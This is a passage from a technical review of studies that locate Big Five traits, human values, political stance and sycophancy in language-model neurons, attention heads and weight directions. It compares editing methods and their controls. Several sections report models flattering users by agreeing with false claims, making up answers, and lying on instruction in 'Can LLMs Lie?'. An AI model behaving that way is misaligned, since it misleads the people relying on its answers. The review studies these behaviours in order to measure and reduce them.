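DPN-LE adds $\gamma s_i$ to each selected neuron's activation to raise the trait, and subtracts the same amount to lower it. A weighted version multiplies the change by a factor between 0.75 and 1, which is higher for neurons with a larger $|d|$. On Llama, the method edits only layers 12 to 31, because high-trait and low-trait prompts produce clearly separate activations from layer 12 onwards. It selects about 72 neurons per layer, or 1,424 in total, compared with roughly 43,000 for NPTI.

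Neurons outside these 1,424 may also carry information about the trait. In layer 12, the number that pass the effect-size test ranges from 3,067 of 14,336 (21%) for agreeableness to 5,799 (41%) for openness. The size cut-off reduces this number to 72, and would do so however widespread the signal was. In the two cases Zheng and colleagues plot, the effect-size test removes only 1–4% of the neurons that pass the size cut-off, or about three per layer at most.

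The label "trait-exclusive" means only that a selected neuron can't be on both the high list and the low list, which is true by definition because $d$ can't be above 0.8 and below −0.8 at once. The selection method doesn't test whether an extraversion neuron also responds to agreeableness or to arithmetic. Even within one trait, a neuron with $d = 0.8$ is far from exclusive. If its activations follow a bell curve, about 21% of high-trait prompts activate it less than the average low-trait prompt does.

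The neurons may also respond to the description the model has just read rather than to what it is about to do. *Psychological Concept Neurons* examines this distinction by looking for neurons tied to the Big Five concepts themselves.

A small number of neurons can still have a large effect. With $\gamma = 1$, Zheng and colleagues varied the share of neurons selected in each layer:

| Share selected | Approximate number of neurons | Trait score | Fluency |
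|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 290 | 7.55 | 9.90 |
| 0.5% | 1,430 | 8.59 | 9.33 |
| 1% | 2,870 | 8.60 | 8.46 |
| 3% | 8,600 | 8.68 | 7.78 |

Editing about 290 neurons achieves 39% of the possible gain, while editing more than 1,430 adds almost no further gain and damages fluency. This is the best evidence here that the trait is concentrated in a small set of neurons. But the selected neurons also receive the largest changes, because the edit is proportional to $s_i$. A useful control would be to skip the top 0.5%, edit the next 0.5%, and scale the edit up to the same total size. If this worked equally well, the top neurons would be convenient places to change the model's behavior rather than the location of the trait.

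### Comparing the methods at the same strength

Zheng and colleagues report a trait score of 9.11 for DPN-LE and much smaller losses on GSM8K than for NPTI. However, these results mostly come from different settings. For the trait score, they chose the best strength for each trait and direction, between 0.8 and 1.5. For the reasoning tests, they used 0.8 throughout, and at that strength the trait score is only 8.02:

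| | Trait score | Fluency | GSM8K, traits raised | GSM8K, traits lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPTI, strength 1.4 | 9.43 | 9.86 | −16.0 | −40.8 |
| DPN-LE, strength 0.8 | 8.02 | 9.85 | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| Weighted DPN-LE, strength 0.8 | 7.84 | 9.89 | −7.1 | −5.9 |
| DPN-LE, best strengths | 9.11 | 9.08 | Not reported in full | Not reported |
| One-adjective prompt | 8.69 | 9.83 | Not reported | Not reported |

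At the edit strength for which GSM8K losses are reported, DPN-LE achieves about half of the possible gain in trait score, compared with 86% for NPTI. It also does worse than a prompt that describes the desired personality in one adjective. A weaker edit should do less harm, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction in GSM8K loss comes from choosing better neurons. Reducing NPTI's strength until its trait score was also about 8 would make the comparison fair.

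In three cases the settings do match, because 0.8 was also the best strength for raising extraversion, neuroticism and openness. DPN-LE lowered GSM8K scores by 6.0, 18.8 and 15.6 points in these cases, while NPTI lowered them by 14.6, 27.6 and 17.6. On average, the drop was about a third smaller with DPN-LE. For openness, editing 98% fewer neurons reduced the drop by only 2 points, which suggests that much of it comes from the change in personality or from editing the most influential neurons, rather than from editing thousands of irrelevant ones.

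On TriviaQA, unweighted DPN-LE lowered scores by 6.2 and 8.2 points, slightly more than NPTI's 5.1 and 6.5. The weighted version lowered them by 4.0 and 5.9, slightly less than NPTI. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* reports an almost negligible effect on general performance when steering Big Five traits with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more interpretable parts. If that result holds on long reasoning tasks, it is possible to change a model's personality with little loss of reasoning.

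### Neurons that change with the topic

NPTI makes one pair of lists for each trait and uses it in every conversation. Wei and colleagues asked whether the same neurons matter when the topic changes. They sorted the PersonalityBench questions into 30 topics, such as money and finance or sports and fitness, and repeated NPTI's search within each topic, with the same 10-point threshold.

The lists of selected neurons changed from topic to topic. Wei and colleagues represented each topic as a vector containing the firing rates of its selected neurons and zeros for all the others, then used principal component analysis to reduce these vectors to a few dimensions. The largest distance between two topics for the same trait was comparable to the distance between different traits. Similar topics tended to be close together, so the variation isn't just noise.

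But this measure probably exaggerates how much the trait neurons differ between topics. Suppose a neuron fires on half of all tokens, and its $\delta$ is 0.11 for finance and 0.09 for sport. Its entry is then 0.5 for finance and zero for sport, although it responds to the trait almost equally in both. The vectors also contain firing rates rather than the differences between high-trait and low-trait answers, so a neuron that responds to words about money can add to the distance between finance and sport regardless of its connection to the trait. Reporting the Jaccard overlap between the topics' lists, and comparing $\delta$ for the same neurons across topics, would show more clearly how much the trait neurons differ.

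Wei and colleagues' method, IRIS, uses the separate lists. For a new question, it compares the model's activations under high-trait and low-trait prompts, and measures the cosine similarity between that difference and each topic's vector. A softmax function turns the 30 similarities into weights that add up to 1:

$$e_t = \frac{\exp(\text{sim}_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{30}\exp(\text{sim}_k)}$$

IRIS then boosts neurons as NPTI does, but multiplies each topic's contribution by its weight. It silences the opposing neurons only for topics with a weight above 0.10.

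On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, IRIS scored 9.59 on PersonalityBench, against 9.43 for NPTI. Nearly all of the gain comes from one trait:

| | NPTI | IRIS |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 9.64 | 9.36 |
| Conscientiousness | 9.25 | 9.09 |
| Extraversion | 9.86 | 9.90 |
| Neuroticism | 9.92 | 9.94 |
| Openness | 8.50 | 9.63 |

Without openness, NPTI would be slightly ahead. The improvement was more even on SPBench, a new set of 450 questions spread equally over the 30 topics. IRIS scored 9.26 on it and NPTI 9.09, and IRIS beat NPTI on all five traits. A detailed prompt scored 9.10 overall but beat IRIS on agreeableness and conscientiousness. Human judges also preferred IRIS, giving it an average rank of 2.18, compared with 2.42 for the detailed prompt and 2.62 for NPTI.

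It is less clear that IRIS does better because it finds the right topic. Wei and colleagues compared its weights with the output of a separately trained topic classifier. On PersonalityBench, the classifier's topic was among IRIS's top two for 6% to 21% of questions, depending on the trait, compared with 7% for random choice. They describe this accuracy as high, but for agreeableness it is no better than chance.

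The formula for the weights supports the same conclusion. Cosine similarities can't differ by more than 2 and usually differ by much less, so the softmax gives most topics a weight near 1/30. For one topic to exceed 0.10 while the other 29 are equal, its similarity would have to be about 1.2 higher than theirs. Unless the code rescales the similarities first, IRIS would hardly ever silence any neurons, and its boost would be close to an average over all topics. The gain over NPTI might then come from a gentler edit. Giving all 30 topics equal weight, or shuffling the weights between questions, would show whether the topic makes any difference.

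## Locating values and sycophancy

An assistant's values and sycophancy affect what it recommends and whether it corrects users who are wrong, whereas its extraversion mostly affects how it sounds. Ye and colleagues' masks for power-seeking already dealt with a trait of this kind. Other groups have looked for such traits in individual neurons, often by adapting the method that Deng and colleagues used for the Big Five.

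### Neurons for Schwartz's values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz grouped human values into four broad dimensions: openness to change (freedom, an exciting life), self-transcendence (equality, helpfulness), conservation (obedience, family security) and self-enhancement (wealth, ambition). In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 640 descriptions of people who hold or reject these values, and 15,000 questions about everyday dilemmas. The model under study then read a description and answered questions as that person.

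For each input, Su and colleagues add up a neuron's activation $a_k$ over all $T$ tokens. They count the neuron as active if the total is above zero, and compare how often this happens for people who hold the value and people who reject it:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_k(i) > 0\Big], \qquad \delta_k = p_k^{+} - p_k^{-}$$

A neuron counts as value-related if $\delta$ is at least 3 percentage points in either direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 0.4% of the neurons in each layer meet this threshold, or at most 57 out of 14,336. Most of these neurons are in the middle layers.

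Deng and colleagues' rule selected about 9.5% of the neurons in a very similar model, even though it required a gap of 10 points. Much of the difference probably comes from how the gap is measured. Suppose a neuron fires on 80% of tokens in one set of texts and 65% in the other. Deng and colleagues would count a gap of 15 points, but the gap here is zero if the neuron's total is positive for every text. The 0.4% figure therefore depends on the selection rule as much as on the model.

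To raise a value, Su and colleagues multiply the activations of its neurons by $1 + 2\delta$ and silence the opposing neurons. A neuron at the 3-point threshold gets a boost of only 6%, so the silencing may do much of the work. A language model then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each answer expressed the value. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| | Openness to change | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Self-enhancement |
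|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value raised | 4.68 | 4.60 | 4.15 | 4.08 |
| Value lowered | 2.21 | 2.30 | 1.86 | 1.20 |
| Difference | 2.47 | 2.30 | 2.29 | 2.88 |
| Difference, best rival method | 2.07 | 1.80 | 1.85 | 2.58 |

The edits clearly work in both directions. But the rival methods are designed to find neurons tied to facts, queries or tasks, not values, and editing the neurons they find still produces a difference 78–90% as large. So many different sets of neurons can apparently shift a value.

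Su and colleagues also edited between 10 and 50 value neurons and compared the effect with editing the same number of random ones. The score rose steadily with the number of value neurons and hardly moved with random neurons. This control is valuable, but they don't say which values of $\delta$ they used for the random neurons. The size of the boost depends on $\delta$, which is close to zero for most random neurons, so unless they substituted larger values, the edit barely changed those neurons.

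The main test questions come from the same dataset as the questions used to find the neurons, and Su and colleagues don't say that they kept the two apart. They also tested on two outside sources, a 40-item values questionnaire called PVQ40 and the ValueBench collection. Across four models and four values, every score for raising a value is 0.12 or 0.13 lower on PVQ40 than on the main test, and 0.06 or 0.07 lower on ValueBench. Separate sets of questions would hardly ever produce such constant gaps, so it's hard to treat the outside results as independent confirmation.

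They measured only one side effect, whether the text stayed clear and grammatical, and used it to choose the 3-point threshold. They acknowledge they didn't test factual accuracy or reasoning. The method also finds neurons by describing a value in the prompt, and *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports that prompted and unprompted values rely on partly different neurons.

### Switching off neurons for Chinese social values

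In *Following the Whispers of Values*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025) switched neurons off, because boosting a neuron can't show that a value depends on it. They studied twelve Chinese social values, including patriotism, equality, dedication and the rule of law. For each value, GPT-4o-mini wrote 6,000 dilemmas for finding neurons and 200 for testing, in both English and Chinese. Each dilemma has one option that upholds the value and one that violates it.

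Hu and colleagues feed the model the dilemmas together with explanations of why the upholding option is right. They record the share of tokens on which each neuron fires for each value, rescale the twelve shares so that they add up to 1, and compute the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{v=1}^{12} \hat p_v \log \hat p_v$$

Entropy is low when a neuron fires mainly for one value. With only three values, two neurons might look like this:

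| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate, patriotism | 9% | 40% |
| Firing rate, equality | 0.5% | 30% |
| Firing rate, dedication | 0.5% | 20% |
| Entropy (maximum 1.10) | 0.39 | 1.06 |

The entropy rule favours neuron 1, whereas a rule based on a 10-point gap would select neuron 2. Neurons that fire rarely and only for one subject may well be responding to its vocabulary, such as words for flags and homelands, rather than to the value itself.

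The method keeps the 1.5% of neurons with the lowest entropy for English and the lowest 2% for Chinese. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1.5% is about 6,900 neurons across all twelve values, and one neuron can belong to several values. Hu and colleagues set each value's neurons to zero in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM3-8B, then asked each model how strongly it supported each option, as a percentage. They measured the change in average stated support, not in choices, and a model whose support falls from 90% to 70% would presumably still pick the same option.

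When a value's neurons were switched off, its drop in support was usually among the four largest. By chance, this would happen for one value in three. The drops were larger for neurons found with Chinese texts. Hu and colleagues show the drops in a heatmap but don't give their average size. The neurons for justice and the rule of law overlapped heavily, and switching off either set also reduced support for the other value.

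They report no random-neuron control and no test of other abilities. The comparison between values partly makes up for the missing control, because general damage should reduce support for all twelve values by similar amounts. The comparison is therefore some evidence that the neurons are necessary for the model's usual level of support, but the loose top-four criterion makes it hard to say how strong that evidence is.

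### When raising one value raises others

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, tested selectivity directly. They found that steering Llama-3-8B towards achievement with an earlier method, ConVA, also raised power and stimulation. They call this value leakage. If $G_{i \to j}$ is the change in value $j$ when the edit targets value $i$, then the leakage, as they describe it, is

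$$\text{Leakage}_{i \to j} = \frac{\max(G_{i \to j},\, 0)}{G_{j \to j}}$$

For example, if targeting power raises power by 40 points and targeting achievement raises power by 10, the leakage from achievement to power is 0.25.

Their own method, NeVA, covers ten narrower Schwartz values. It first trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction $w$ in the residual stream that best separates texts expressing a value from texts that don't. It then selects the neurons whose output vectors $v_k$ point most strongly along $w$ or against it, and edits them:

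$$s_k = \cos(v_k, w), \qquad a_k' = a_k\big(1 + \text{sign}(a_k)\,\text{sign}(s_k)\,\beta\big)$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a supporting neuron's activation rises from 0.4 to 0.6, or from −0.4 to −0.2, and an opposing neuron's falls from 0.4 to 0.2, or from −0.4 to −0.6. All four changes push towards the value. Firing rates alone can't show whether a neuron supports or opposes the value.

Yang and colleagues report the highest success rate on all ten values and less leakage than ConVA, with most of the remaining leakage going to related values. But their leakage measure counts only increases, so an edit that raised achievement and made the model much less benevolent would be scored as having no leakage to benevolence.

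General ability was mostly preserved. The average MMLU score fell from 65.7% to 64.1% for Llama-3-8B, the same drop as with ConVA, and changed by 0.2 points or less for Llama-2-13B and Qwen2.5-7B.

### Political leaning

Fine-tuning a model on right-leaning answers about one topic, such as race, also moves its answers on other topics to the right. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons responsible. For each of six topics, they fine-tuned one copy of a model to lean left and another to lean right. They ran both copies on the same texts and scored each neuron by the root-mean-square difference between its activations in the two copies.

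With a cut-off of 5%, 4.35% of all neurons passed on all six topics, and Zhang and colleagues call these general political neurons. The other 0.65% are topic-specific, which by their definition includes neurons that pass on five topics.

The two shares add up to the cut-off, so about 87% of each topic's list seems to be common to all six topics. Wei and colleagues found much more variation between topics for the Big Five. However, the shared neurons may not be political. A squared difference favours neurons with large activations, and these might differ between any two fine-tuned copies, such as one trained on formal answers and one on informal ones.

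Zhang and colleagues tested the neurons in two ways. First, they copied activations from a right-leaning model into the original one. Copying the general neurons moved Llama-3.1-8B to the right across topics, while copying a topic's own neurons mostly affected that topic. Second, they froze the general neurons during right-leaning fine-tuning. The figures below measure how far the model's stance spread to other topics, on a scale where −1 is fully left-leaning and 1 fully right-leaning:

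| Topic used in fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.847 | 0.433 | 0.907 |
| Race | 0.517 | 0.278 | 0.717 |
| Economy | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 |
| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.479 | 0.691 |
| Gender | 0.499 | 0.396 | 0.514 |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.577 |

The reported average reduction of 20.6% appears to be a drop of 0.21 on this scale. The spread fell by about a third. Freezing random neurons didn't reduce it, so the choice of neurons matters. But two-thirds of the spread remained, so fine-tuning can also change a model's general leaning through other weights. Automatic scores for the grammar and relevance of the answers changed little.

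### Retraining the weights linked to sycophancy

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, try to remove sycophancy by fine-tuning a small part of Gemma-2, an open model from Google. Their method has six steps:

1. Collect pairs of answers. Gemini answers a question as it stands, and then again after the user has asserted something false. In one example, it first links the Die Brücke artists to Expressionism, then agrees with a user who says they were Impressionists.
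2. Run the pairs through Gemma-2 and encode the activations with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each vector as a longer list of features, most of them zero.
3. Train a linear probe to tell sycophantic answers from honest ones. It gives each feature $j$ a weight $u_j$.
4. Map the probe back to the model. Each feature has a decoder vector $D_j$, and the sum $q = \sum_j u_j D_j$ has one entry for each number in the vector that enters the MLP block.
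5. Select the entries of $q$ with the largest absolute values, across all the chosen layers, until they make up 20% of the total. This takes 3.2% of the entries in the 2-billion-parameter model and 2.8% in the 9-billion one.
6. Fine-tune on honest answers to questions that invite flattery, using a mask $M$ to block changes to all other weights:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,(M \odot \nabla_W \mathcal{L})$$

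Here $\eta$ is the step size. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's predictions.

O'Brien and colleagues call the selected entries neurons, but they aren't hidden units of the MLP block. Each entry feeds into every hidden unit in its layer. The method unfreezes the weights that read from the selected entries and the weights that write back to them. It therefore changes about 3% of the MLP weights in nine layers of the smaller model and eleven of the larger one, spread across all the hidden units in those layers.

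Deng and colleagues' edits last only while the software that applies them is running, and a user can vary their strength from one answer to the next. Fine-tuning changes the weights in the model file, so anyone who downloads the new file gets the change in every conversation, and undoing it requires the old weights. Training also writes new information into the weights, whereas boosting a neuron uses the weights the model already had. If fine-tuning succeeds, it therefore shows that changing these weights is enough to alter sycophancy, but not that they caused it before.

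Three of the tests ask the model to choose between two answers, one of which matches the user's stated view. The table gives the percentage of matching answers. "Plain probe" refers to a variant that trains the probe on raw activations, without the autoencoder:

| | 2B, original | 2B, fine-tuned | 2B, plain probe | 9B, original | 9B, fine-tuned | 9B, plain probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language research | 91.3 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 98.6 | 83.4 | 79.9 |
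| Philosophy | 90.4 | 50.2 | 54.0 | 98.7 | 60.8 | 69.6 |
| Politics | 50.2 | 79.6 | 86.4 | 74.2 | 86.1 | 92.2 |

Sycophancy fell sharply on language research and philosophy but rose on politics in both models. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless list politics among the tests that improved. The scores near 50% are also ambiguous. If users' views are evenly split, a model that sticks to its own opinion and a model that answers at random will both score about 50%.

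Other results were mixed. On a set of 53 open-ended questions, the smaller model chose the sycophantic answer as often as before, and the larger one chose it more often. Both models copied users' positions less but became more accepting of delusional statements.

The plain probe produced much the same pattern, although O'Brien and colleagues say its top weights differ strongly from those of the autoencoder probe. This suggests that the training examples matter more than the exact choice of weights. Fine-tuning a random 3% of the weights would show how much the choice matters, but they report neither this test nor any benchmark of general ability. They warn that training so few weights can easily go too far and make a model forget other things.

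### Putting weights back to restore honesty

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, also change stored weights, but by restoring them to earlier values. They define honesty as recognising and admitting when a question has no known answer. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA questions, it made up answers more often. Linear probes on its activations could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so Shi and colleagues suspected that the model had lost only its tendency to express doubt.

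They score a neuron's importance $s$ by the average squared gradient of the loss, once on honesty examples and once on the fine-tuning task, and combine the two:

$$r = s^{\text{hon}} \log \frac{s^{\text{hon}}}{s^{\text{task}}}$$

A neuron with scores of 4 for honesty and 1 for the task gets $r = 5.5$, while one with 10 for both gets $r = 0$. The method resets the top-ranked neurons in the layers where fine-tuning had changed them most, then adds a small correction so that the reset neurons work with the unchanged weights.

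Shi and colleagues report recovering 33% of the lost honesty overall. On questions about things that don't exist, the F1 score for spotting unanswerable questions rose from 35.5 to 71.9, while accuracy on HotpotQA fell only from 30.7% to 30.3%. But a model can raise its F1 by refusing too much, since refusing every question scores about 67 on a balanced test. On another test, FalseQA, F1 rose from 56.5 to 68.3, but the gap between refusa rates for unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from 23.3 to 17.6 points. The model had become more reluctant to answer there without getting better at telling the two kinds of question apart. On the other four tests, the gap widened.

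### Doubling ten neurons

*A Few Bad Neurons* trains the selected weights. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) change neurons without training. They select the neurons that push the model towards "No" when a user says something false.

The method looks at the first word of the answer. Before choosing it, the model gives every possible token a score, or logit. Liu and colleagues take the gap between the scores for "No" and "Yes", which corresponds to a fixed direction $d$ in the final vector. They then run the model on a pair of questions, such as "The capital of France is Paris, right?" and the same question with London. Each neuron's importance is

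$$I_n = \underbrace{(d \cdot w_n)}_{\text{push towards "No"}} \times \underbrace{(a_n^{\text{false}} - a_n^{\text{true}})}_{\text{change in activation}}$$

where $w_n$ is the vector that the neuron writes to the residual stream. Three made-up neurons show why both factors matter:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards "No" | 0.50 | 0.01 | −0.40 |
| Activation, true premise | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
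| Activation, false premise | 1.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Importance | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Neuron 1 both reacts to the false premise and affects the answer. Neuron 2 reacts most but hardly affects the answer, while neuron 3 affects the answer but hardly reacts to the premise. The formula covers only a neuron's direct effect on the output, so it can miss neurons that affect the output through later layers. Finding the neurons takes two runs per question and no gradients.

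Liu and colleagues doubled the output of the ten neurons they had identified and counted how often the model corrected a false premise:

| Test questions | Before | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 16 used to find the neurons, Qwen3-4B | 9 (56%) | 14 (88%) |
| 50 held-out, Qwen3-4B | 22 (44%) | 36 (72%) |
| 200 from TruthfulQA, Qwen3-4B | 98 (49%) | 126 (63%) |
| 200 from TruthfulQA, Qwen3.5-2B | 103 (52%) | 176 (88%) |

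The gain on the 50 held-out questions is too large to be likely by chance, and it shows that the neurons aren't specific to the 16 questions used to identify them. On Qwen3-4B, the gain is half as large on TruthfulQA, a collection of common misconceptions. Multiplying by five instead of two made the text less coherent.

However, all of these questions contain false premises. Since the method selects neurons that push towards "No", doubling them might just make the model contradict people more. A model that also rejected true statements would get the same high scores. Including questions with true premises, about Paris as well as London, would settle this.

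In another experiment, on Qwen3.5-2B, Liu and colleagues let the model answer correctly and then had the user object. The model gave in on 11 of 30 questions, and on none after they switched off 20 neurons. But switching off ten neurons also reduced its rate of correcting false premises on TruthfulQA from 52% to zero. They conclude that the same neurons make the model second-guess whatever came before, which helps when the user starts with a false premise and hurts when the model has just answered correctly.

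The neurons may also control how an answer opens more than they control the model's beliefs. With ten of them off, the model agreed that London was the capital of France, then wrote that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris is the capital of France.

### How the studies checked their results

| | Questions not used in the search | Random control | Other abilities tested |
|---|---|---|---|
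| Su and colleagues, values | Two outside sources | Yes, details unclear | Clear, grammatical text |
| Hu and colleagues, Chinese values | 200 dilemmas per value, from the same generator | None reported | None reported |
| Zhang and colleagues, politics | Two outside questionnaires | Yes | Grammar and relevance |
| O'Brien and colleagues, sycophancy | Several outside benchmarks | None reported | None reported |
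| Liu and colleagues, sycophancy | 50 held-out questions and TruthfulQA | None reported for sycophancy | None reported |

Zhang and colleagues have the most convincing control, and Liu and colleagues have the clearest test on new questions. None of these five studies checked mathematics or multi-step reasoning, where Zheng and colleagues saw the largest losses from editing Big Five neurons. Yang and colleagues' MMLU scores are only partly reassuring, because MMLU involves choosing between short answers, a task that personality edits tended to harm little.

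### Attention heads and different kinds of sycophancy

All of these methods search only the MLP blocks, so they can't find a trait that depends mainly on attention. Each attention block has several heads that work separately. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses probes to look for sycophancy in individual heads and then steers those heads. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), changing the outputs of heads shifted the models' political leaning in several languages.

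In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about simple facts and looked for the attention heads whose removal reduced lying most. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced false answers to the level of its ordinary mistakes. But some of the attention they traced runs from the word "lie" in the prompt. Removing those heads may stop the model from following the instruction, in which case they would matter less in a model that deceives without being told to. The paper does give examples of the effect carrying over to longer conversations.

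Sycophancy may not be a single trait either. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed kinds across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that saw only the text identified the right kind 57.8% of the time, whereas the model's activations separated all three perfectly from layer 14 onwards. Perfect separation means little unless it is tested on situations the classifier hasn't seen, because vectors with thousands of entries can separate 948 examples however they are labelled. Jain and colleagues also found that the three kinds rely on different attention circuits. If so, a search for neurons that uses one sort of question could miss those involved in the other kinds. This might be why O'Brien and colleagues' models became less sycophantic about philosophy and more sycophantic about politics.

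## Traits as directions rather than subsets

The searches for value and sycophancy neurons return a list of parts. According to a rival account, a trait involves nearly all the weights or activations a little, so no short list can be right. The trait would instead be identified by the proportions in which they change, which define a direction in weight or activation space.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and extraversion is the direction (0.6, 0.8). The model's extraversion is then 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second. This equals 2.0 when the activations are 2 and 1, and also when they are 0 and 2.5. Deleting the first activation would remove 60% of the extraversion in the first case and none in the second. Anyone who knows the direction can measure or change the trait, even though neither activation is an "extraversion neuron".

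### Subtracting one model from another

The same idea works for weights. Ilharco and colleagues introduced the standard method, task arithmetic, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). It fine-tunes a copy of a model on examples of some behaviour, subtracts the original weights, and adds a scaled version of the difference back:

$$\phi = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \theta' = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\phi$$

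Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the fine-tuned model, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives a model halfway between the original and the fine-tuned one, and a negative $\alpha$ moves the original model away from the fine-tuned one.

Sun, Baek and Kim applied this to the Big Five. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times, each time on 10,000 dialogues for the high or low end of one trait, and varied $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 2.0. The correlation between $\alpha$ and the questionnaire score was above 0.9. Above $\alpha = 1$, the trait was stronger than in the fine-tuned model. At $\alpha = 1$, the disagreeable model wrote that it cared only about people who could help it reach its goals, and at $\alpha = 2$ it told the user they were a pawn.

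This smooth response fits the direction account, but it doesn't rule out the subset account. If only a thousand weights had changed, scaling those changes would also alter the trait gradually.

Taking a trait away worked less well. Sun, Baek and Kim subtracted each difference from the original model, which should have produced the opposite trait:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
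|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| High-trait difference subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Low-trait difference subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

The paper reports that subtracting a low-trait difference raised the score, but in its table, all five scores in the last row are below the original model's. Both kinds of subtraction lowered every trait score, and subtracting the high-trait difference lowered the scores more. The edited models also began to claim that, as AIs, they had no feelings, which probably led to low ratings on most questions.

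The ten differences have a lot in common, which would explain this. Sun, Baek and Kim found cosine similarities above 0.3 between them, whereas two random directions among billions of weights would have a similarity very close to zero. All ten models had learned to chat about themselves like people, so subtracting any one difference also removed some of that. A two-weight example shows the problem and a way round it:

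| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Fine-tuned to be extraverted | 0.56 | −0.16 |
| Fine-tuned to be introverted | 0.54 | −0.22 |
| Extraverted difference | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Introverted difference | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| Original minus extraverted difference | 0.44 | −0.24 |
| Extraverted minus introverted difference | +0.02 | +0.06 |

Weight 1 rises in both fine-tuned models, so most of its change has nothing to do with extraversion. Subtracting the extraverted difference lowers it to 0.44, further from the introverted model than where it started. The shared change mostly cancels out in the last row. Subtracting that row from the original gives 0.48 and −0.26, which barely changes weight 1 and moves weight 2 in the introverted direction.

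Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, use weight differences between models trained on contrasting styles to control style. Fierro and Roger do the same for behaviour in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025). They reduce sycophancy by subtracting the weight changes of one small fine-tune from those of its opposite, and report that the effect often carries over to new situations better than a steering vector's does.

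### How widely the difference is spread

Researchers can test whether a weight difference depends on particular entries by deleting most of them at random. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, trained adapters (small added matrices) that make a model answer in analogies, bullet points or archaic language, and combined them by task arithmetic. The combined models followed the intended styles 78.2% of the time. When Kunda and colleagues deleted a random 90% of each adapter's entries and scaled up the rest to compensate, the figure was 78.5%.

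So no individual weight change matters much, but the test doesn't show whether the trait is spread over the whole network or confined to a million weights. If it were confined to a million, randomly deleting 90% of their changes would leave 100,000, and scaling those up tenfold would keep the combined effect about the same. The result only rules out a trait that depends on a handful of weights, which hardly anyone proposes. A more informative test would delete whole regions, such as all the changes in ten neighbouring layers, or keep only the changes to the neurons that Deng and colleagues' method selects.

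When Sun, Baek and Kim combined five traits, randomly deleting half of each difference even raised the average correlation between intended and measured traits from 0.58 to 0.65, presumably because the remaining differences overlapped less. The correlation was above 0.9 with a single trait, so combined traits still interfere with one another.

The differences transfer to related models. Adding the high-extraversion difference to a model fine-tuned to play Beethoven raised its extraversion score from 2.4 to 3.9. In a Korean version of the model, the same difference, learned from English dialogues, raised the score from 3.15 to 4.44, while the low-extraversion difference lowered it only slightly, to 3.00. The Korean result makes it unlikely that the high-extraversion difference mainly makes the model use more English words about parties and friends.

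### Persona vectors

Steering vectors apply the same idea to activations. The best-known version for personality comes from Chen and colleagues' *Persona Vectors* (2025). As Lambert explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. For sycophancy, the researcher has the model answer the same questions under instructions that encourage flattery and instructions that discourage it, then averages the residual-stream vectors from each set of answers. The persona vector is the difference between the averages:

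$$v = \bar h_{\text{with trait}} - \bar h_{\text{without trait}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, v$$

Adding the vector while the model generates text strengthens the trait, and a negative $\alpha$ weakens it. Projecting the model's activations onto $v$ measures how strongly the trait is present without changing the model, so developers can watch for fine-tuning that makes a model more sycophantic. Lambert also describes later work that extracts ten such vectors, one for each end of each Big Five scale, and adds them to combine traits.

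The calculation of a persona vector resembles Zheng and colleagues' neuron selection, which also starts from a difference in means. They keep only the largest 0.5% of the differences in each layer, whereas a persona vector includes all of them.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used this method to map many characters at once. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five sets of instructions, giving 1,200 answers. A judge model removed the answers that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations from the rest to get a vector for the role. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the roles differed most.

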